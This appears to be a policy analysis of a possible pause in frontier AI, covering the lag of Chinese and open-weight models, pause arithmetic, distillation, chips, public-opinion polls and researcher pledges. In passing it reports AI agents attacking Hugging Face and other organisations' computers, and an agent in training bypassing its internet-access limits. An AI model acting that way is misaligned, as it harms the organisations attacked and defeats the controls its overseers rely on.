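| Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The later figures are larger, but they come from different tests, so they don't establish that China is falling further behind.

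The true lag may well be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, as on public ones. But it also notes that people who run private benchmarks often access Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may make the models look worse than they are. CAISI, the American government's testing body, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

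Estimates of the lag can also become outdated quickly. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on some important benchmarks. The release shows how little warning the signers of a pledge might get, though it doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because he was talking specifically about cyber abilities.

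An outsider would probably catch up sooner with a pledge that left out Google or Meta than with one that left out every Chinese company. In Epoch AI's May table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 158.2 points, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had between 155.1 and 156.6. At the usual gain of 14 points a year, even the lowest of these was less than three months behind GPT-5.5, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, was almost six months behind. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

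### How long a pause would last

All of these lags measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking measure from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a pause, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast the followers improve from now on.

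How far a developer lags behind the leaders can differ considerably from how long it would take to catch up with their current level. In Epoch's data, open-weight models matched what the leaders had achieved four months earlier, but they were eight points behind, a gap that would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. The two measures differ because models improve in jumps, so a follower can match a fairly recent model when the leaders have just made another large jump.

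The time until the followers draw level is:

lag ÷ (followers' speed − leaders' speed)

Both speeds are shares of the leaders' usual speed. The table uses four and seven months as the lag.

| Lag | Leaders stop, followers at full speed | Leaders stop, followers at half speed | Leaders at three-quarters speed, followers at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
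| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

If the leaders went at three-quarters speed and the followers at half speed, the followers would never draw level.

A mild slowdown can last longer than a full stop before the followers catch up, but it doesn't delay the frontier any more if they keep going at full speed. Sixteen months at three-quarters speed delays the frontier by four months, as does a four-month stop. The signers can't delay the frontier by more than their lead unless the followers slow down too. If the signers went at a quarter of their usual speed and followers seven months behind went at half speed, the pledge could run for 28 months before the followers caught up, and it would delay the frontier by 21 months.

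The leaders would also have to resume training before the followers caught up. A training run might take three months. If the followers were four months behind and working at full speed, companies that had stopped completely could wait only one month before starting to train the models they needed to stay ahead. If the lag were seven months, they could wait four. Companies that had only slowed down would be better placed because they would already have newer models in development.

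Companies in the pledge would start losing customers before they were overtaken. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models could solve reliably cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The relative difference was much larger between DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 28 cents, and Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50. Many customers pay American prices because they want the best model, and they would have less reason to as other companies' models got closer to it.

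A pause also affects safety before any company overtakes the leaders. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before open-weight models have similar abilities without the same safeguards. Nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters have been published. If the leaders stopped and Chinese companies caught up and published their models, the world's most capable hacking tools would be free to download. Without a pause, equally capable tools would still become free to download later, but the leaders would then have better models to defend with.

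### Learning from American models

Whether Chinese companies would continue at full or half speed depends partly on distillation. The argument that they would slow down along with the Americans is speculation, as mtslive admitted. The newsletter suggested testing it by measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. A company with so much less compute can find better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil their models.

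Companies left out of a pledge are unlikely to make up the difference by inventing better methods. Testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and the leaders also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying the leaders' methods helps more. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors made their own within months. But American companies can copy Chinese methods too, especially when the Chinese companies publish their models.

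Distillation helps the followers most, though the evidence on how much is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, this cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on one test and over a hundred on another. A broader comparison using Olmo 3, an open model, puts the saving at a factor of six or less. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

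Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a similar view. The American investment firm says Chinese companies have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and thinks distillation mainly shortens the expensive final stage of catching up to the frontier. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it.

For a pause, the most important limit of distillation is that it helps a company catch up with a stronger model rather than overtake it. In the R1 experiment, the four smaller models for which Epoch gives scores all did worse than R1 on each of three tests. The closest scored 62 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1. A company can go further by adding its own training, but that requires its own research and computing power.

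The leaders' existing models would stay on sale during a pause, so Chinese companies could keep distilling them until they caught up. Distillation is therefore a poor reason to expect these companies to close the gap at half speed, though a better one to expect them to slow down once they are level and have no stronger model to learn from. Withholding the best models from the public, as Musk suggested, would also slow their progress, but the signers would lose the income from selling those models.

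### Access to chips

Chinese companies' progress beyond the frontier would depend mainly on computing power. If computing power were all that mattered, a company with a tenth as much as the leaders would be about a year and a half behind, since the largest training runs grow tenfold in roughly that time. The measured lags are less than half that. Copying, distillation and clever engineering presumably explain much of the difference, but copying and distillation would help far less at the frontier.

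Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of advanced chips, while export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy and China's own chip industry is behind. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and his company has postponed releases for lack of chips. He has an interest in persuading his government to help, so his opinion is weaker evidence than the delays.

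The gap could narrow faster if Chinese companies smuggled more chips or rented more abroad, or if their government paid for a much larger programme. A slowdown might also make chips easier to get, because American companies that cancelled large training runs would probably order fewer, and the manufacturers would look for other customers. This would put more pressure on export controls just when the signers relied on them most.

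Computing power also limits how much a developer can use AI to do AI research. Epoch expects such use to become a much larger advantage within a few years, and it could widen the gap between companies with more and less computing power. Signers that agreed not to use their models for AI research would give up some of that advantage. A Chinese company that had drawn level could use an equally good model for research, but would have far fewer chips to run it on. Half speed is therefore more plausible for Chinese companies after they draw level than before, although nobody has measured how fast they would progress without a leader to follow.

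## How willing and able different countries are to bear the cost

Computing power limits how fast the followers could go, but companies and governments also choose how fast to go. Their willingness to slow down depends on how much they will give up to do so, and their actions are better evidence of this than their statements. Ability means control over the developers, chips or markets that determine how fast the frontier moves.

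A country can be willing to bear the cost without being able to, or the reverse. The United States could slow frontier AI development more than any other country, but its government refuses to. Brazilians prefer AI rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, but none of the leading developers is based in Brazil.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

The most useful comparison between countries is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026). It reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. A polling company recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels.

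Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. The random variation allowed Lundgren and Tallberg to calculate how much each feature affected people's choices.

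Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, about 43 per cent of all pairs. When the aims differed, the gap must have been closer to 21 points, or roughly 61 to 39 per cent. Overall, respondents also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly as they preferred safety to innovation.

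Respondents also rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7. The averages are in the second column.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
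| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but if Chinese people had no preference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.072). Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The Chinese result meets that standard without the survey weights, which correct for groups under-represented in the sample. Chinese people therefore probably do prefer safety, but less strongly than Germans or Britons.

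The two countries that matter most for a slowdown are also the two where respondents showed no preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see a similar pattern in trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. Chinese respondents most liked national rules made by their own government. This slightly strengthens the case for separate pledges with matching terms.

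The people closest to power may also be less cautious than the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller among respondents who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those who had none of these.

The experiment included no question about slowing frontier development. Someone who chose safety over innovation in policing may have been thinking of face recognition, and might not object to OpenAI training its next model on schedule. The experiment also took place seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier favour safety more strongly, so support for safety may have grown since then.

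### When falling behind China is the price

American pollsters have asked more directly about costs. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most chose stricter rules, even if this could mean giving up the lead, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives neither percentages nor the exact question, so the size of the majority is unknown.

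A 2024 poll shows how much wording can matter. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be first. The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for caution, and the word "careful" favours that option because few people will tell an interviewer they oppose being careful.

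In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent supported this while 9 per cent opposed it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

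The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC got a similar answer that month when they asked about AI without including a price in the question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

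Many Americans care about their country being ahead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead that highly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found less urgency. In that survey, 43 per cent said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. The share was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30.

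Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI, against 12 per cent who thought the US was. Most measurements put American models several months ahead. Pew's finding makes the Change Research result harder to interpret, because someone who thinks China already leads may not see losing the lead as much of a sacrifice.

In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted AI to slow down rather than stop, and thought the US had to develop it faster than China. Both are possible if American companies slow down without losing their lead, or if Chinese companies slow down too. Americans who hold both views might support a mild American pledge or a joint pledge with China, but would probably oppose a long American pause while China continued developing AI.

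Americans may also be fairly relaxed about international oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the RAND survey to ask Americans who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above", but more than half of those who chose a form of oversight picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

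None of these questions mentions a personal sacrifice, such as a smaller pension or a longer wait for a new medicine. The polls are therefore good evidence that American voters would tolerate a slowdown, but weaker evidence that they would make large sacrifices for one.

### Chinese students and a worldwide pause

The most direct Chinese evidence is an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities (Corvino and Li, 2024, in *Survey*). Asked whether they would support "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", about 35 per cent agreed and 43 per cent disagreed.

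Americans had been much keener on a pause a year earlier. Corvino and Li cite a YouGov poll in which 58 to 61 per cent supported a pause on some AI development, depending on the wording, and another American survey that put support at 51 per cent. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, had asked Chinese respondents a similar question. Of those, 27 per cent would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6 per cent would pause all research on large models.

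Of the students, 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When Corvino and Li asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 61 per cent said it would not. But only 17 per cent thought AI could become a threat to the human race, so most of the students had little reason to want a pause.

A worldwide pause would also have stopped Chinese companies from catching up, which may have made some students less willing to support it, though Corvino and Li did not ask for reasons. Students at two elite universities don't represent the country as a whole, and respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them cautious in their answers. Many of these students will probably become influential, so their views matter out of proportion to their number. Those views may well have changed since 2024, because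 models could do far less then.

### Would people slow down if others did?

Multi-country surveys have mostly asked about things that require little sacrifice from respondents. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years. Worry is a reason to accept some sacrifice, but the ranking doesn't measure how much people would accept.

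The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) does specify a trade-off, though not for AI. Across all the countries surveyed, 55 per cent agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it had to compromise on national interests. In India 81 per cent agreed, as did 73 per cent in South Korea but only 34 per cent in Japan. India's result is a reason not to read too much into general goodwill, because Indians had one of the weakest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

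None of these surveys asked people in several countries about a conditional slowdown, which is what a conditional pledge would require. A pollster could randomly split respondents in America, China and Europe into two groups. One group would say whether companies in their country should slow down alone, and the other whether they should slow down if the other countries' companies did too. The difference between the groups would show how much the condition matters to people. If Chinese support were far higher with the condition, the case for including Chinese companies from the start would be much stronger.

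*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for experts: a survey in the United States and China on the risks of AI and the best ways to deal with them. The paper predicts that many answers will contradict each other, but raises the hope of some unexpected agreement across borders.

### Governments

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI.

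Bessent's stated objection was to pausing alone. His argument would be much weaker if China agreed to pause and Washington could check that it had. President Trump's objection is broader, since he opposes international regulation that might stifle AI and wants the US to have the world's most powerful systems. A joint pause that held both countries at their current levels would keep America ahead, so it wouldn't obviously conflict with his aim of having the most powerful systems. It would be a worse deal for China, which would have to give up trying to catch up.

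Checking compliance would also get harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two leading powers stop improving AI but continue safety research. Under its assumptions, both gain because the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, and neither falls behind the other. They could use some of the savings to pay for verification. But each could still gain by advancing in secret, and both keep adding computing power during the pause.

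Suppose one country is a year behind another when the pause begins, and its computing power doubles during the pause. If progress is proportional to computing power, it could then secretly reach the other country's frozen level in about six months instead of twelve, and inspectors would have half as long to notice and respond. A government that feared cheating would therefore want limits on new chips as well, or a short pause.

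The US government has so far accepted economic costs in AI policy to protect the American lead, not to slow frontier development. Its export controls, for example, cost American chip makers sales in China.

Beijing's stated priorities are to develop AI quickly and to control it. Corvino and Li describe a Communist Party decision of July 2024 that named AI as one of eight technologies critical to China's modernisation and also called for a system to oversee AI safety. They found that the state had made no major investment in safety research at that time. Despite their hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal, Chinese officials have kept talking to Washington about safety, but they have not publicly offered to slow training. It is unclear whether they would do so in exchange for an American slowdown, partly because the American government has never offered one.

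The European Union has gone further than either in making developers pay for safety. The AI Act imposes costs on every large developer that sells models there, including Europe's own Mistral. But AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) says governments are pushing for lighter rules to encourage innovation, and finds citizens in six countries much less enthusiastic. A poll that Perrigo reported on early in 2025, in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, suggests a similar gap in Britain.

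People may also doubt that their government would run a slowdown well. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

### What companies gave up in 2026

Several senior figures at leading AI companies have said they would like to slow down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

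Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who asked for a pacing framework, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence because they delayed the companies' own work. OpenAI said on 18 August that after the attack on Hugging Face it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

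OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. It said it would suspend other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it had presumably lifted at least part of the pause by then.

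OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public that year, according to Pointer (2026) in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Pointer doesn't connect the two decisions, so only the cancelled release clearly counts as a cost of caution. Customers got the next version of Astra in mid-November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October release.

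The companies gave up something by pausing, but little compared with what a joint slowdown would require. At the usual rate of progress, two weeks adds about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. Each company also acted after its own agents had broken into other organisations' computers, when it badly needed to reassure customers and governments. The pauses show that a leading company can hold back some of its work for a few weeks while its rivals carry on. It is much less certain that one would do so for months because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

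Comparable evidence about Chinese companies is harder to find. Zhipu's delays came from a shortage of chips, so they are not evidence that it would wait for safety reasons. A Chinese company could delay a risky model without announcing it, or on quiet instructions from officials, so safety pauses may have happened even if none are known outside China.

### Countries without a leading developer

Some countries that train no leading models control parts of the chip supply chain that developers need. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, included Taiwan partly because of the strategic importance of its semiconductor industry. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Japan supplies other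 equipment and materials.

These governments could help with a slowdown by reporting large chip orders or by refusing to supply companies that broke an agreement. But if the signers cancelled large training runs, chip makers would lose orders, and their home countries would lose jobs and tax revenue. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a survey of 1,000 people in Taiwan about AI weapons, but their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept such losses.

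Restricting the supply of chips influences developers slowly, because they already own enough to continue training for some time. Restricting their access to customers works faster. The EU could in principle make participation in a slowdown a condition of selling models there, though its present law doesn't. India also has a very large market. But this leverage works best on companies that want to sell abroad, and a Chinese developer with enough customers at home might ignore it.

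Britain's main contribution would probably be expertise. AISI already tests both American and Chinese models, and Google DeepMind is based in London, which gives the British government some influence over a leading developer. The American and Chinese governments might both accept British evaluators as outsiders, although Beijing could well consider them too close to Washington.

Rankings of national AI strength are a poor guide to how willing and able countries are to bear the cost. Lundgren and Tallberg's paper uses an index that puts Germany and India in the world's top ten, but neither has a developer that could take over the frontier.

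The table combines this evidence. Its ability ratings are rough judgements of how much influence each country has over a slowdown, not of how strong its AI industry is.

| Country | Willingness | Ability | Quality of the evidence on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public wants slower development and a lead over China; government refuses; companies have made short, partial pauses | Very high: most leading developers, and control over many chip exports | Good on opinion, thin on how much people would give up |
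| China | Public probably leans towards safety and prefers national rules; students leaned against a pause in 2024; government has not publicly offered to slow down | High: several strong developers that the state can direct, but fewer chips | Thin, especially on government and companies |
| United Kingdom | Public prefers safety and international rules; government appears less strict | Moderate: model testing, and some influence over Google DeepMind | Thin on a slowdown |
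| Germany and the rest of the EU | Germans prefer safety and international rules; EU law already imposes costs, but governments want lighter rules | Moderate: a large market, heavy fines and Mistral | Thin on a slowdown |
| India | Modest preference for safety; strong general support for cooperation at a national cost | Low to moderate: a large market | Thin, and the question about cost was not about AI |
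| Brazil and South Africa | Public prefers safety and international rules | Low | Thin on any cost |
| South Korea | Strong general support for cooperation at a national cost | Moderate: memory chips | Very thin, nothing specific to AI |
| Japan | Weak general support for cooperation at a national cost | Moderate: chipmaking equipment and materials | Very thin, nothing specific to AI |
| Taiwan | Unclear | High over new chips, low over existing ones | Almost none |
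| Netherlands | Unclear | High over chipmaking machines, but slow to take effect | Almost none |

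## Pledges made by researchers instead of companies

In 2026 the leading American companies paused parts of their work for a few weeks, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to limit training. Some people who want a slowdown have therefore turned to the staff of frontier developers, who could stop work even if their employers and governments wanted them to continue. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this as one way to slow the field. Researchers could agree that certain systems are too dangerous to build until there is good reason to think them safe.

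### How much power the staff have

Few people know how to train a leading model, which helps explain why the leading companies pay even early-career researchers so much. If the researchers at one company stopped work, the company could try to hire replacements from its competitors, but not if the competitors' researchers had stopped too. Researchers at several companies therefore have more power together than the same number at one company.

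OpenAI's employees used this kind of power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days. The episode is good evidence that staff can overrule a board. It is almost no evidence that they would give up money to do so, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs and Altman's return protected the value of their shares.

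In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies continued the work. The contract was also a tiny part of Google's business, whereas frontier AI is a significant part.

Staff may lose their power as AI does more of their work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its Claude models already wrote most of the code it merged. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July that the models did more every month, including designing and analysing experiments. A walkout matters less to a company whose models can continue the work without its staff. This is a problem for a researchers' pledge, because many supporters of pacing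 want to slow down just when AI can do its own research.

A pledge among employees might avoid some of the antitrust problems that a pledge among companies would cause. American antitrust law has exempted ordinary union activity since 1914. But Congress wrote that exemption with pay and working conditions in mind, so it may not cover a walkout over the speed of AI development. The exemption would help even less if chief executives signed too, because a court could then treat the pledge as an agreement between their companies.

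### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint effort by these employees so far is probably *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition to Washington mentioned earlier, published on 28 July. According to the petition, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with the risks. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

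Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement's site calls the signers "employees of frontier AI companies", but the names show that the organisers used the term loosely. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the site's list made on the day of publication, includes people from Microsoft, Amazon, a company called Inherent and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, as well as recruiters, sales staff and lawyers. This does no harm on a request to the government. On a pledge to stop work, however, a recruiter's signature would count as much as that of the head of pretraining, even though the recruiter's stopping would slow development far less.

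Of the 1,134 signers in that copy, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, so employees of four American companies provided over 98 per cent of the signatures. The other 18 included several people at Thinking Machines and one anonymous employee of Mistral. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that xAI was conspicuously missing, and no signer appears to have worked for a Chinese developer. The list doesn't give the signers' nationalities, which can't be inferred from their employers because American companies employ many foreigners. One signer at Anthropic, Christian Ryan, mentioned in his comment that he was a foreign national.

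The total had grown to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, but this was still a small share of the companies' staff. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
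| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Trask counted signers from all of Google and at least one of them works in its cloud business. But the list was less than a day old, and senior people signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, as did the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

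### What it cost to sign

Signing the statement required very little of most signers. It contains no request for companies to slow down now or for employees to do anything. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it, so staff at those companies who signed were hardly defying their employers.

Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The public list gives only their employers, and readers have to take the organisers' word for those. The organisers evidently knew some identities they didn't publish. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to show the pseudonym.

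Far fewer people signed a letter that criticised the companies. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. They asked the companies, among other things, not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, according to Engadget. The risk of signing probably explains much of the difference, but models had also become much more capable by 2026.

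### How far the signers disagreed

The statement's vague wording helped it attract so many signatories. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it should be, because people with either worry could then sign.

In the comments that akrolsmir copied, signers disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a researched plan than an improvised one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted to shift effort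 towards safety rather than reduce research.

They were just as divided about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination between American laboratories was feasible and the race with China was the much larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown that it wanted to work together on safety. Dean Ball of OpenAI, commenting elsewhere, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow.

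Only 70 of the 1,324 signers left comments, so nobody knows how common each opinion is. But the comments vary enough that a signature can't be taken to mean that the signer is willing to stop work, or even wants a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

### A promise to walk away

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026 on the forum LessWrong, asks for much more. Its author wanted feedback on a conditional pledge by researchers and was not in a position to organise one. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. (The biologists had an easier decision, since no company's main business depended on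 mirror life.)

Under the proposal, an organiser would first survey staff at the frontier laboratories to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what would stop them. If enough people were interested, the organiser would then build a secure website to collect signatures.

Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees of each frontier laboratory had signed. The proposal does not specify either number. Signers could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to work on anything except safety.

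Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names confidential unless the pledge took effect. Until then it would publish only a running total of signers at each laboratory, under labels such as "Org. A". The totals would show the public how many people were prepared to make a sacrifice, and would give signers some warning before they had to make it. Anyone who left their laboratory would be expected to withdraw from the pledge.

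The weakest part is the proof of employment. An organiser could email each signer's work address, but the employer may be able to read the message, and the author concludes that every method carries some risk. The running totals could also reveal information. If a small laboratory had three signers, its managers might guess which total was theirs and start looking for the signers. Managers at a large laboratory could see the total approaching N and have time to offer concessions or make threats.

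A signer who keeps working after the pledge takes effect faces no penalty except embarrassment when their name is published. Someone who expects the pledge to fail can also sign it in protest, without expecting to have to stop work. The number of signers would therefore be higher than the number who would stop, but it would still be better evidence of willingness to stop than signatures on a statement that requires nothing of its signers.

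### Objections from the replies

One reader suggested that progress might depend mainly on computing power and data, in which case a researchers' strike would achieve little. The author replied that the companies were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that the researchers might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

The same reader wanted a stronger pledge requiring signers to work on safety during the pause. This would make better use of the time, but it might exclude people who could pause only by taking a holiday.

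The reader's best objection was that a one-year pause would also need xAI's staff. Using scores from Epoch AI's general index, the reader estimated that the laboratories they trusted least, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader. The author replied, in the exchange preserved with the original post, that both companies were already on the list.

That answer is less reassuring after July, when xAI was missing from a statement that had almost no downside to signing. Because the pledge requires N signers at each laboratory, the staff of any laboratory on the list, including xAI, could prevent it from taking effect by not signing.

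The seven companies on the list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonshot and Zhipu are missing, although both are probably within 12 months of the best models. Alibaba is included, although it is less certain to be within that range. Under this list, Alibaba's staff could block the pledge, while Moonshot's staff couldn't sign it.

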